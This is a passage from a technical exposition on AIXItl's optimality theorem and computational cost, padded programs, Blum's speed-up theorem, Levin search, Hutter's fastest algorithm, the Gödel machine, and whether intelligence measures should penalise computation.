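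3. Add a timer to each remaining program. If the program has not finished within $t$ steps in some cycle, the timer stops it, sets its claim to 0 and substitutes an arbitrary action.

It then repeats three steps in every cycle:

4. Run all the candidates on the history so far.
5. Find the candidate with the highest claim and take its action.
6. Receive the next observation and reward.

AIXItl may follow a different candidate in each cycle, so every candidate must be able to continue from a history that other candidates' choices produced.

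There are about $2^l$ programs of length up to $l$, and each may run for $t$ steps, so a cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. The set-up takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, because there are $2^{l_P}$ strings and checking each takes about $l_P^2$ steps. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where AIXItl first appeared, gives $l_P \cdot 2^{l_P}$ for the set-up, which differs by a factor of $l_P$, small compared with $2^{l_P}$.

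With $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, there are about a million candidates, and each cycle takes about $10^{12}$ steps. On a machine that runs a billion steps per second, a single candidate takes at most a thousandth of a second per cycle, and AIXItl takes about 17 minutes. The set-up takes far longer. If proofs can be up to 100 bits long, AIXItl takes about $10^{34}$ steps to check them all, or about 400 million billion years on the same machine. Even these limits of 20 bits for programs and 100 bits for proofs are unrealistically small. Few useful programs fit into 20 bits, and a proof about a program will typically be much longer than the program. For programs of one gigabyte, the factor $2^l$ has about 2.4 billion digits.

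AIXItl runs its set-up only once, so the set-up computation per cycle approaches zero over an infinite lifetime. But Hutter points out that for any reasonable number of cycles, the set-up takes far more computation than all the cycles together.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter's optimality theorem compares programs by their claims. He calls a program $p$ effectively more or equally intelligent than $p'$ if, in every cycle and after every history, $p$'s claim is at least as high as that of $p'$. Many pairs of programs can't be ranked this way, because each has the higher claim after some histories.

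The theorem covers every program $p$ that outputs an action and a claim in each cycle and meets three conditions:

- Its length is at most $l$.
- It takes at most $t$ steps per cycle.
- A proof of length at most $l_P$ shows that it is a valid approximation.

A single AIXItl with these settings is effectively more or equally intelligent than every program that meets the conditions, and it needs no advance information about which program will do best. The proof is that any such program passes the proof check and the length check, and the timer never stops it. AIXItl therefore includes the program's claim in its comparison, and the highest claim is at least as high.

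AIXItl does not belong to the class of programs it matches or beats, because it exceeds their time limit. Its code is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of $l \cdot t \cdot l_P$, but it takes about $10^{12}$ steps per cycle when those programs are limited to $10^6$. If the limit is raised to $10^{12}$, AIXItl needs about $10^{18}$ steps. The theorem therefore leaves open whether another program could do better with the time AIXItl actually uses.

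The effective order compares claims, so it can separate two programs with the same policy, which the universal intelligence score can't do. If two programs always take the same actions but one claims 0.9 and the other 0, the first is effectively more intelligent, although both would earn the same reward. They differ in how well they can justify their actions, and speed doesn't affect the ranking. A program and its padded copy take the same actions and make the same claims, so they tie.

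A higher claim also doesn't guarantee that AIXItl earns more. Suppose candidate A has a plan that will bring a reward of 10 in cycle 3. It claims 10 in cycle 1, and AIXItl takes A's first action. In cycle 2, A can justify a claim of only 1, while B claims 2. AIXItl switches to B and ends up with 2, but A on its own would have earned 10. Neither candidate overstated its expected reward. Hutter similarly warns that taking over another player's chess game halfway through is usually hard, and suggests that switching works best between loosely connected episodes.

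The condition on proofs excludes other good programs. A program may find good actions quickly but take too long to justify them with a high claim, so AIXItl has no basis for following it. Other programs are valid, but the shortest proof of their validity is longer than $l_P$, or no proof exists. Hutter doubts that complex agents can find good actions without some kind of justification, but he accepts that they may be unable to turn that justification into an estimate of future reward in a reasonable time.

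Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow. The highest claims can approach the best achievable value. But Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI isn't limit computable, which rules out exact convergence in the cases their result covers. If AIXItl's choices always settled on AIXI's, running it with larger and larger limits would be an anytime algorithm for AIXI, and no such algorithm exists in those cases.

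### Padding a candidate and padding AIXItl

Suppose a candidate needs 900,000 steps per cycle and the limit is 1,000,000. AIXItl admits it and considers its claims. With 50,000 useless steps added, it still finishes in time, and AIXItl treats it the same way. With 200,000 added, it needs 1,100,000 steps, so the timer stops it in every cycle and sets its claim to 0. If the original claims 0.7 and the next-best candidate claims 0.6, AIXItl would follow the original but not this padded copy.

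The kind of padding determines how soon a padded candidate exceeds the limit. The table shows this for the earlier example of a program that needs $1{,}000 \times k$ steps in cycle $k$, with a limit of 1,000,000 steps.

| Candidate | Last cycle in which it finishes in time |
|---|---|
| Original program | 1,000 |
| Constant padding (1,000,000 more steps) | none |
| Fixed factor (10 times) | 100 |
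| Unbounded padding ($2^k$ more steps) | 19 |

Even the original program fails the theorem's time condition if the agent lives for more than 1,000 cycles, because the condition applies to every cycle.

Stopping a padded copy rarely changes what AIXItl does. AIXItl tries all short programs, so its candidates normally include the unpadded original, which it can follow instead. The padded copy matters only if the original is missing, for instance because only the copy has a short enough proof.

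Suppose we instead pad AIXItl itself, so that it runs its usual algorithm and then counts to $10^{12}$ before outputting the chosen action. The padded variant has the same candidates with the same timers, which don't count the added steps. It therefore makes the same claims and takes the same actions, so the theorem's guarantee against every program in the class still holds. Each cycle takes about twice as long, but "on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$" ignores constant factors, so the statement about computation time also remains true. Unbounded padding would make that statement false, but the guarantee would still hold.

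AIXItl's time limit therefore penalises slow candidate programs, but it does not penalise AIXItl itself for being slow. Ranking AIXItl above its padded variant would require a time limit on AIXItl as a whole, like the one bounded optimality applies to all programs on a given machine.

### Slower without being worse

Hutter compares AIXItl's method with one aspect of human thinking, in which a person considers several possible reactions, estimates their consequences as well as time allows, and picks the best. AIXItl does something similar, but it tries every short program and needs rigorous proofs for its estimates, which it finds by blind exhaustive search. Hutter writes that this method is inferior "only" in the computation time required, not in the quality of the outputs.

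This is exactly true of a padded variant, whose outputs are identical to the original's. It is less certain when AIXItl is compared with another agent, such as a person, because the theorem about AIXItl concerns provable claims, and the other agent may choose good actions without being able to prove anything about them.

Hutter's example of an encrypted message shows how much the remark leaves out. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the two primes can decrypt messages quickly. Anyone else can follow a short rule, which is to find the primes first and then decrypt. Because the rule is short, AIXI needs very little information to learn it, and Hutter counts the task as easy for AIXI. But finding the primes can take an extremely long time. A program that stores the primes and one that searches for them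 can return the same messages, but perhaps only the first will finish within $t$ steps. Hutter calls separating learning speed from computing speed a key insight of his theory. He adds that computation time matters in the real world, and that he invented AIXItl for this reason.

### The brute-force objection

A common objection is that AIXItl is just brute-force search, and that its theorem is close to a tautology. If nothing is known about where a solution lies, no method can do better than trying everything. But real problems have structure, and a program that uses that structure can find a solution much sooner. On this view, AIXItl is a poor standard for algorithms, since almost any sensible program is better in practice.

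Some defenders correctly reply that AIXI can't be a brute-force search because it specifies no algorithm. That reply doesn't cover AIXItl, which is an algorithm and searches exhaustively through proofs and programs. A better reply is that the theorem doesn't assume a world without structure. AIXI's weights favour simple environments, and the rivals include specialised programs that exploit particular kinds of structure. If a specialised program is short and fast enough and has a short enough proof, AIXItl's claims are at least as high as that program's.

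But the objection is right about efficiency. AIXItl matches a specialised program by running it along with about $2^l$ others in every cycle, even if most of them have never made the highest claim. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) uses "grind" for success that takes a lot of computation and "grasp" for the performance a system can reach on various computation budgets. AIXItl's candidates may have plenty of grasp, but AIXItl selects among them by grind. Sunehag also notes that AIXI's ideal policy leaves out the computation saved by working something out once and reusing the result.

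*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a less wasteful way to divide a search's time. The method, which is for prediction, runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time, so its slowdown relative to any given program is "only" exponential in that program's own length. Matching a 10-bit program would take roughly a thousand times as long as running it alone, even if the search also covers 20-bit programs. With a 20-bit limit, AIXItl runs about a million candidates whichever one it selects.

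Hutter called the factor $2^l$ unreasonably large and thought a direct implementation would be possible for toy environments at best. He expected the factor to be very difficult to remove in practice without losing generality, although his theorem on fastest programs removes it in theory. His *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) states that the factor can be reduced in various ways, and recommends AIXI as the gold standard for practical programs. The algorithms in Hutter, Quarel and Catt's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead approximate AIXI by updating beliefs efficiently and planning with samples of possible futures. AIXI can be a target for such programs because it defines which actions are best. AIXItl's theorem is better understood as a proof that a computable agent can match a whole class of others than as a model of how to compute.

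AIXItl's heavy use of computation also weakens the guarantee in practice. Computers that could run AIXItl for $10^{12}$ steps per cycle could run other programs for as long, and those programs might be part of AIXItl's environment. AIXItl's candidates, with $10^6$ steps each, might be unable to predict them.

### A game that AIXItl may never learn

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* (2014), a LessWrong post by the user itaibn0, argues that AIXItl can also choose poor actions. The example uses SHA-512, a function that turns any input into a 512-bit string and is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. In each round of the game, the agent sees a 512-bit string $h$, presses button 0 or button 1, and then sees a 256-bit string $s$ that SHA-512 turns into $h$. Pressing 1 always earns a dollar and pressing 0 earns nothing, so a person would soon ignore the strings and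 keep pressing 1.

According to itaibn0, AIXI should do the same most of the time. The simplest explanation of the past rounds is that the game picks a random $s$, calculates $h$ from it and rewards button 1. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can work out that the new $h$ also comes from some $s$ and that the explanation still fits.

AIXItl can't establish this before it acts. Only about one in $2^{256}$ of all 512-bit strings comes from a 256-bit input, and checking every input would take far more than $t$ steps. A candidate's claims must be valid after every history, including those in which $h$ has no matching $s$, so the candidate can't count any reward that depends on the simple explanation. It can rely only on explanations that are certain to fit, such as that $h$ came from an $s$ in every earlier round but is a random string this time.

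Such explanations treat the present round as special, so they may treat its reward as special too. One of them might reverse the buttons in this round, so that pressing 0 is rewarded. If the reference machine makes this explanation shorter than one in which 1 is still rewarded, AIXItl presses 0. It gets nothing and learns that the explanation was wrong, but in the next round it can form the same explanation with the new round as the exception. AIXItl could go on pressing 0 forever. itaibn0 attributes this to AIXItl's poor handling of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that an agent has not had time to work out. A sensible agent would assume that the new $h$ is like all the previous ones.

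One commenter replied that the link between $h$ and $s$ has nothing to do with the reward, so AIXItl should do as well as it would if both strings were random noise. itaibn0 then asked what an agent should do if it learned that the new $h$ had no matching $s$. Such an agent would know that the game had changed and might reasonably change its strategy. AIXItl acts as if it had learned that there is no matching $s$, though it has only failed to find a proof.

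Counting bits supports itaibn0 on this point. If both strings were noise, every explanation would need 768 bits for each past round, and an explanation that treated the present round as special would only be longer. In the actual game, an explanation that uses the link needs 256 bits per past round. After ten rounds, "linked until now, random this time" is about 5,000 bits shorter than "always noise" and so has vastly more weight. The two games therefore differ for AIXItl, even though the strings never affect the reward.

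The argument is only a sketch, and itaibn0 acknowledges having no proof even for the part about AIXI. It also depends on an unlucky choice of reference machine. In an ordinary programming language, a program that changes only the source of $h$ is probably shorter than one that also reverses the buttons, in which case AIXItl would press 1.

When the failure occurs, more computation would fix it only if the candidates could use that computation. With a limit $t$ large enough to try all $2^{256}$ inputs, a candidate could find the matching $s$, justify a high claim for button 1 and change AIXItl's choice. If AIXItl instead spent the same number of steps counting after it had chosen, it would still press button 0.

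## Whether a fastest program exists for a given behaviour

Deleting the useless steps from a padded variant gives back the original program, which takes the same actions sooner. But the original may be wasteful too. It might use insertion sort where merge sort would be faster, and someone may later find a method faster than merge sort. For some computable functions, such improvements never end, so we cannot assume that every computable policy has a fastest program against which to measure the waste in the others.

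"Fastest" is only meaningful up to some tolerance. Levin (2020) notes in *Fundamentals of Computing* that a machine can do the same work in a fraction of the time by using a larger alphabet, in which one symbol stands for several old ones. This does not make the method better, so complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, allows any tolerance $R$, such as $R(n) = 10n$ or $R(n) = 2^n$. A program is optimal up to $R$ if, compared with any other program for the same function, it takes at most $R(n)$ steps where the other takes $n$, on all but finitely many inputs.

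### Blum's speed-up theorem

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no optimal program, however generous the tolerance. Choose any computable $R$. There is then a computable function $f$, with only 0 and 1 as outputs, such that for every program $p$ that computes $f$, another program $q$ also computes $f$ and satisfies

$$R(\text{time}_q(x)) \leq \text{time}_p(x) \quad \text{for all but finitely many inputs } x.$$

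With $R(n) = 2^n$, whenever $p$ takes $2^{65{,}536}$ steps on an input that isn't an exception, $q$ takes at most 65,536. The theorem also applies to $q$, so a third program is exponentially faster than $q$, and the sequence continues without end. The improvements must stop on any single input, because no program takes less than one step. But they can continue on larger inputs, because each new program has its own finite set of exceptions and running times on larger inputs are long enough to reduce further.

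Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, illustrate the theorem with two computers, one unimaginably fast and the other limited to one operation every hundred years. For some functions, whatever program the fast computer runs, some program on the slow computer finishes sooner on all sufficiently large inputs.

Their proof measures memory instead of time, because a machine can reuse memory, which simplifies the bookkeeping. Let $h$ be a function that grows so fast that each value exceeds 2 to the power of the previous one. It could begin 1, 3, 9, 513, $2^{513} + 1$. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define $f$ one input at a time:

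1. On input $n$, look for the lowest-numbered program $i$, up to $n$, that is still on the list and finishes using fewer than $h(n-i)$ memory cells.
2. If there is one, make $f(n)$ differ from its output and cross the program off the list.
3. If there is none, set $f(n) = 0$.

A program that computes $f$ is never crossed off the list, since crossing it off would make its output wrong. Program $i$ can therefore compute $f$ only if it uses at least $h(n-i)$ cells on all but finitely many inputs. This requirement is strictest for low-numbered programs.

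The definition of $f$ also allows a shortcut. Each program leaves the list at most once, so there is an input after which none of the first 20 leaves it. A new program can store the answers up to that input in a table and ignore those 20 programs afterwards, so it needs at most $h(n-21)$ memory cells. If program 20 computes $f$, it needs at least $h(n-20)$ cells, which is more than $2^{h(n-21)}$, so the new program uses exponentially less memory. The new program also has a number in the list, so the same argument gives another program that uses exponentially less memory than it does. Any two reasonable measures of resource use are related by a computable function, so the result carries over from memory to time.

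The proof shows that a better program exists without giving a way to write it. Nobody can tell in general which of the 20 programs will eventually leave the list, so nobody knows how long the table must be. Blum proved in 1971 that no procedure can turn every program for such a function into a much faster one, so this obstacle is unavoidable for large speed-ups. As van Emde Boas explains, the new program could instead store just the number of low-numbered programs that will ever leave the list. That number is between 0 and 20, so one of 21 known candidates is right. But the right candidate may be slow on the first inputs, and nobody knows how many.

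### Functions that do have a fastest program

Blum's theorem states that for each tolerance some function has no optimal program. It does not state that every program can be beaten by a faster one, as people sometimes summarise it. A policy that always moves left is a simple counterexample to that summary, because no program can be faster than one that outputs "left" at once. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that, for any measure of the resources a program uses, many functions have a program that is optimal up to a fixed tolerance. Levin gives a similar result, Michael Rabin's compression theorem from 1959. For a wide class of running times, it provides a function that a program can compute in that time, up to a constant factor, but no faster.

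One can show that a program is optimal up to a constant factor by proving a lower bound on the time any program needs and checking that this program meets it. Comparison sorting is the standard example. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports a widespread belief that no "natural problem" has Blum's kind of speed-up. The functions in Blum's proof are artificial, since they were constructed only so that their values differ from the outputs of fast programs.

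A weaker kind of speed-up does occur in natural problems. Van Emde Boas gives the example of deciding whether a text-search pattern, written in a certain compact notation, fails to match some string. For every program that solves this problem, another also solves it and uses very little memory on infinitely many inputs where the first needs an exponential amount. The second program need not be better on other inputs, so neither has to be the best overall. In the dispute over padding, the comparison is simpler because the unpadded program is faster on every input.

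### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a single program that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor, on a large class of problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One example is finding two primes whose product is 8,633. Once a program proposes 89 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer.

Levin search runs all programs in parallel and checks everything they output, so nobody has to know in advance which program is good. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the time, so the search takes at most $2^{\ell}$ times as long as that program would take to find the answer and check it. This factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and about $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit program. But it doesn't depend on the size of the number to be factored, so no program can be faster than Levin search by more than a constant factor in the long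 run.

Levin search can't remove the padding from an agent's program. To check a proposed action against the padded program's policy, it would have to run the padded program, which is the computation it is meant to avoid. Searching for a policy that earns a high reward is no easier, because testing a single behaviour for its lifelong reward would use up the agent's entire life, as Schmidhuber (2003) observes in *Gödel Machines*. A search for faster agents therefore needs a way to know that a program has the right policy without trying it out.

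### Recognising that two programs share a policy

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "always moves left", rather than properties of its text, such as its length. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Levin derives the theorem from a result by Stephen Kleene. If a computable procedure replaces every program with some program, at least one program computes the same function as its replacement. Suppose a test could decide whether a program computes a given policy. A procedure could then replace every program that passes with one that fails, and vice versa. No program would compute the same function as its replacement, which contradicts Kleene's result.

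The difficulty remains even if both programs are certain to produce an action in every cycle. For any program $q$, we can build an agent that runs $q$ for $k$ steps in cycle $k$, then moves right if $q$ has halted and left otherwise. A second agent moves left in every cycle. If $q$ never halts, the first agent is a padded variant of the second, because running $q$ never affects its actions. If $q$ halts after a million steps, the two agents first act differently in cycle 1,000,000. An algorithm that could recognise every padded variant would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

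Checking whether two programs behave identically can still be easy in particular cases. If a loop counts on a spare part of the tape and no later instruction reads the count, one can quickly prove that deleting the loop leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. For agents with a short, fixed lifetime, one can also check every possible history. For other cases, the general method is to look for a proof.

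### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, builds an algorithm on this idea. It starts from any program $p^*$, which may be very slow, and computes the same function. It runs three processes at once:

1. The first, with 10% of the time, goes through all proofs in a formal system in order of length. When a proof shows that some program $p$ computes the same function as $p^*$ and never takes more than $t_p(x)$ steps on input $x$, the process adds $p$ and this time bound to a list.
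2. The second, also with 10%, calculates the listed bounds for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest one. It works on all the bounds in parallel, and gives more time to shorter programs with shorter bounds.
3. The third, with 80%, runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then for 4, 8 and so on. Each time it switches to the best program found so far. When a program finishes, the third process outputs the result and stops the other two.

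At the start, the best program is $p^*$ itself, so the algorithm produces an answer even if it never finds a useful proof. For every program $p$ that the first process could add to the list, Hutter proves that the total time is at most

$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p.$$

Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound $t_p(x)$. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on the program $p$ but not on the input.

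The factor 5 comes from the restarts. Suppose the best program needs 1,024 steps. Hutter's algorithm accepts a result only if it arrives in fewer steps than the period allows, so the program is one step too slow for the period of 1,024 steps and finishes halfway through the next period, of 2,048. By then the third process has used 3,071 steps, which is 80% of the total, so the whole algorithm takes about 3,839 steps. Hutter's proof counts the last period in full, which raises the third process's steps to 4,095 and the total to about 5,119, almost exactly five times 1,024. Hutter could reduce the factor to just above 4 by giving the third process more of the time. In Schmidhuber's later account of the algorithm, the factor is only slightly above 1.

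The other two terms account for the time spent on the search. The constant $d_p$ is 40 times 2 to the power of the combined length of $p$ and its time bound. If that length is 120 bits, $d_p$ is about $5 \times 10^{37}$. The constant $c_p$ grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even a short proof of 1,000 bits makes it about $10^{309}$. Hutter calls these bounds "tremendous" and presents the work partly as a warning about notation that hides constants.

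Hutter illustrates his algorithm with matrix multiplication. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps for two $n \times n$ matrices, and a known method takes time proportional to $n^{2.81}$. If an undiscovered method provably takes time proportional to $n^2 \log n$, Hutter's algorithm already runs within five times that method's proven time bound, apart from the overheads. Levin search could not do this, because checking a proposed product takes too long.

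If a program has no time bound that is quick to calculate, its running time, found by counting steps, can serve as the bound. The algorithm is still optimal up to a constant factor, but the factor is $5 + d_p$ instead of 5. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) interprets Hutter's term "well-defined" as requiring both a proof of correctness and a provable time bound that is quick to calculate.

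### Giving Hutter's algorithm a padded program

Hutter extends the algorithm to programs that read a stream of inputs and write a stream of outputs, which lets it run an agent. The first process continues its proof search across cycles, so the agent incurs the overhead $c_p$ only once.

Suppose $p^*$ is a padded variant of a program that takes $1{,}000 \times k$ steps in cycle $k$, and a short proof shows that the padding is useless. Hutter's algorithm will eventually find the unpadded program and take at most about $5{,}000 \times k$ steps. If the padding multiplies the running time by ten, $p^*$ takes $10{,}000 \times k$ steps, so Hutter's algorithm ends up faster. If the padding only triples the running time, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement, because $3{,}000 \times k$ is less than $5{,}000 \times k$. The same is true if the padding adds a constant number of steps per cycle,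 once $k$ is large enough.

Even in the tenfold case, if the algorithm treats each history as a new problem and repeats its proof search in every cycle, the overhead of $10^{309}$ steps exceeds the saving of $5{,}000 \times k$ until about cycle $2 \times 10^{305}$. If the search instead continues from cycle to cycle, the saving exceeds the overhead sooner, but still far beyond any realistic lifetime.

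### Why the two theorems are consistent

Blum's speedup theorem shows that for some functions, every program has a much faster equivalent. Hutter's algorithm can compute these functions too, and no program with a proof of its correctness and running time is faster by more than a constant factor. The two results are consistent because the faster programs in Blum's theorem may lack such proofs.

Suppose $f$ has exponential speed-up, and let $M$ be Hutter's algorithm for $f$. By Blum's theorem, some program $q$ also computes $f$ and satisfies $2^{\text{time}_q(x)} \leq \text{time}_M(x)$ on all but finitely many inputs. If a proof in the system showed that $q$ computes $f$, then $M$ would find that proof, and Hutter's bound would give $\text{time}_M(x) \leq (5 + d_q) \cdot \text{time}_q(x) + c_q$. But an exponential eventually exceeds any linear function, so the two inequalities conflict on large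 inputs. Therefore the system contains no proof that $q$ computes $f$, even though $q$ does compute it.

Blum had already used a similar argument to show that, for a function with a large enough speed-up, no algorithm can list programs for the function so that for every program that computes it, the list contains a much faster one. If such a list existed, running its programs in parallel would give a program about as fast as the best of them. An algorithm can list the programs that have proofs, and Hutter's algorithm is in effect a careful way to run them in parallel. The argument doesn't extend to the set of all programs for a function because, as van Emde Boas notes, no algorithm can list that set.

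A proof may not exist even when the padding is simple. Suppose the agent that runs $q$ for $k$ steps in cycle $k$ uses a $q$ that searches for a contradiction in the formal system and halts if it finds one. If the system is consistent, $q$ never halts, so the agent always moves left and the search is padding. But proving that the agent always moves left would amount to proving that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent, sufficiently strong system can prove its own consistency. Hutter's algorithm, given this agent as $p^*$, would therefore never add the simple "always left" program to its list. A stronger formal system could supply the proof, but it could not prove its own consistency either.

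The same limit applies to Hutter's algorithm. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the system can't prove $M$ equivalent to $p^*$, because $M$ is correct only if the system proves no falsehoods about programs. A comparison that relied on proofs in this system would therefore not show that $M$ and $p^*$ have the same policy.

The proof requirement also changes the relation between speed and length. In Blum's construction, faster programs need ever longer tables. Hutter takes the shortest program provably equivalent to $p^*$ and uses it in place of $p^*$ in his algorithm. He proves that the resulting program is nearly as fast as any that meets the proof requirement, and at most a constant number of bits longer than that shortest program. Longer programs can save a limited number of steps, but they can't improve the rate at which the running time grows.

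### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithm never changes its own search procedure, so it always has the same huge constants. Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 to avoid this. It is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite would be useful.

The machine starts with one program for dealing with the environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the known properties of the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher uses a form of Levin search over short proof-generating programs to find a theorem stating that switching to a particular new program now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code.

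If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so this option includes every rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for another. This optimality is relative to the axioms and the initial search, so the result need not be the fastest program for any function.

Suppose the machine begins with a padded program that needs 1,000 steps to choose an action and then counts for another 9,000. Each action earns a reward of 1, and $10^{12}$ steps of life remain. Leaving aside the time spent on the proof search, the events would go roughly as follows:

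1. One of the proof-generating programs reads the machine's code and derives that nothing uses the result of the counting.
2. It writes a replacement program without the loop.
3. It proves that the replacement is worth more. The padded program would take about $10^8$ more actions, and the unpadded one would take about $10^9$. If the switch uses a million steps, it costs about 1,000 actions.
4. The machine confirms that the theorem has the required form and that there is still time to act on it, and hands control to the replacement.

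The proof only has to show which of the two utilities is higher, not their exact values. In a similar example from Schmidhuber, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time the change takes.

The Gödel machine deletes the padding loop because Schmidhuber measures its lifetime in computation steps, so slower actions mean fewer rewards. AIXI's model counts interaction cycles instead. With a fixed number of cycles and no penalty for computation, the padded and unpadded programs have the same utility. The theorem that deleting the loop increases utility would then be false, so the machine would keep the padding. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts any rewrite that provably doesn't make things worse. This version could delete the loop, but it could also insert one.

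The proof requirement can also stop the Gödel machine from removing padding that reduces reward. Suppose the agent that searches for a contradiction now searches the machine's own axioms, and moves right if it finds one. To delete the search, the machine has to prove that doing so increases utility, not that it preserves the policy. If moving right earns nothing, deleting the search is an improvement whether or not a contradiction turns up. But if moving right would earn an enormous reward, the machine must prove that the search will keep failing. It can't prove this for an unlimited life if its axioms are consistent. For a limited life, a proof exists because the search covers only finitely many steps, but finding it may take as long as the search itself.

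Schmidhuber accepts such limits, citing Blum's and Rice's theorems. He adds that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a Gödel machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. He also argues that if no proof shows that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much about it either.

A Gödel machine could start with AIXItl as its program for interacting with its environment. The time AIXItl spends on its initial proof search counts against the machine's utility. In an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, the machine could find a short proof that it is better to interrupt this search and press the lever. Unlike Hutter's fastest algorithm, the Gödel machine may change the policy along with the program, so it could end up acting differently from AIXItl.

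### What this means for AIXItl and AIXI

AIXItl with fixed limits is an ordinary program, so all these theorems apply to it, but Blum's endless speed-up can't occur. With limits of 20 bits and a million steps, AIXItl takes about $10^{12}$ steps per cycle after its preparation, no matter how many cycles it has run. Any program with the same policy takes at least one step per cycle. If every such program had an alternative that was twice as fast in all but finitely many cycles, 40 successive replacements would bring the time below this minimum. At least one program for AIXItl's policy therefore has no such alternative.

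The best program for the policy might need almost $10^{12}$ steps per cycle or only a few thousand, and a theorem that ignores constant factors can't show which. Hutter's fastest algorithm could take AIXItl as $p^*$ and would in the long run come within a factor of five of any faster program that has the required proof. But a factor of five is too loose to separate AIXItl from a padded version that takes twice as long per cycle. If AIXItl's limits grew with its age, the argument from constant time per cycle would fail too, and the theorems above don't establish whether that agent's policy has a fastest program.

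None of these theorems applies directly to AIXI, because no ordinary program computes its policy. The limit-computable versions in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* don't fit Blum's theory either, which counts the steps a program takes before it halts with an answer. These versions produce a series of guesses without halting.

Lynch, Meyer and Fischer (1976), in *Relativization of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, extended Blum's theory to machines with an oracle and proved that any two complexity measures are still related by a computable function. It therefore makes sense to ask whether AIXI's policy has a fastest program on such a machine, but the answer depends on the oracle. If the oracle returns AIXI's next action for any history, the fastest program passes on the history and copies the reply. With a weaker oracle that only solves halting problems, the program has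 to work out the action itself, and the general theory does not determine whether there is always a faster program.

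## Scores that charge for computation

A score can penalise padding by deducting points for the computation each program uses, even if nobody knows the fastest program for a policy. Researchers disagree about whether such a penalty belongs in a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "superfluous, or wrong". In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang makes them part of the definition.

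### A rat with human abilities

Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not mention limits on computing power. If such limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them, so the definition doesn't need to include them. If they are avoidable, including them would lead to wrong judgments. Someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also object to a test that uses only efficiently solvable problems, since an agent that could also solve harder ones would surely be more intelligent.

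Legg and Hutter add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. The unpadded program is like the rat, because it can do everything its padded copy can with less computation. On this view the two programs are equally intelligent, but the unpadded one is more efficient. Legg and Hutter say that a key goal of AI is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence.

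The argument that a score needs no separate penalty for computation is weaker for AIXI and its padded variant. If the environment kept changing while the agent computed, the padded program would act later and might receive less reward, so reward alone could reveal the difference. But every environment in the universal intelligence score pauses until the agent acts, so the score leaves out the time pressure that was supposed to make a penalty unnecessary.

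The rat example also varies the brain's size, not its speed. A rat that could solve the same problems as a human, but took a year over each instead of a minute, would be a harder case. Psychological testing doesn't settle the question either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, note that IQ tests usually have a time limit, yet psychologists class them as tests of potential, not speed, because weak test-takers seem unable to solve many hard problems however long they are given.

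Wang's definition requires an intelligent system to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system's hardware is finite, and new tasks can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines. Most AI programs don't meet this requirement, although they run on finite computers. If an algorithm takes three seconds, a user who can wait only two gets no answer, and waiting longer than three doesn't improve the answer. Such a program has enough resources for the problems it attempts and doesn't attempt any others. Wang calls this computation and reserves the word "intelligence" for coping with a shortage.

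This requirement doesn't rank programs by the number of steps they take. A three-second algorithm fails it, and so does the same algorithm padded to take six seconds. But an algorithm that keeps improving its answer and can give its best one so far whenever a user interrupts might qualify as intelligent. Padding it with a counting loop that nobody can interrupt would remove that ability, so the padded variant would not qualify. AIXI and padded AIXI both fail because AIXI assumes unlimited resources.

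Wang replies to Legg and Hutter that AIXI leaves out a defining feature of intelligence, the need to work with limited resources. Wang argues that a system with limited resources has fundamentally different properties from one with unlimited resources, and doesn't necessarily become more like it as its resources grow. Leike and Hutter's proof that some versions of AIXI are not limit computable partly supports this claim, but slightly suboptimal versions can be approximated. Wang adds that the difference between limited and unlimited systems remains whichever deserves the label "intelligent". Both sides can therefore agree that the unpadded program does the same job with less computation. Their substantive disagreement is about AIXI, which Legg and Hutter use as the upper end of the scale and Wang considers largely irrelevant to systems with limited time.

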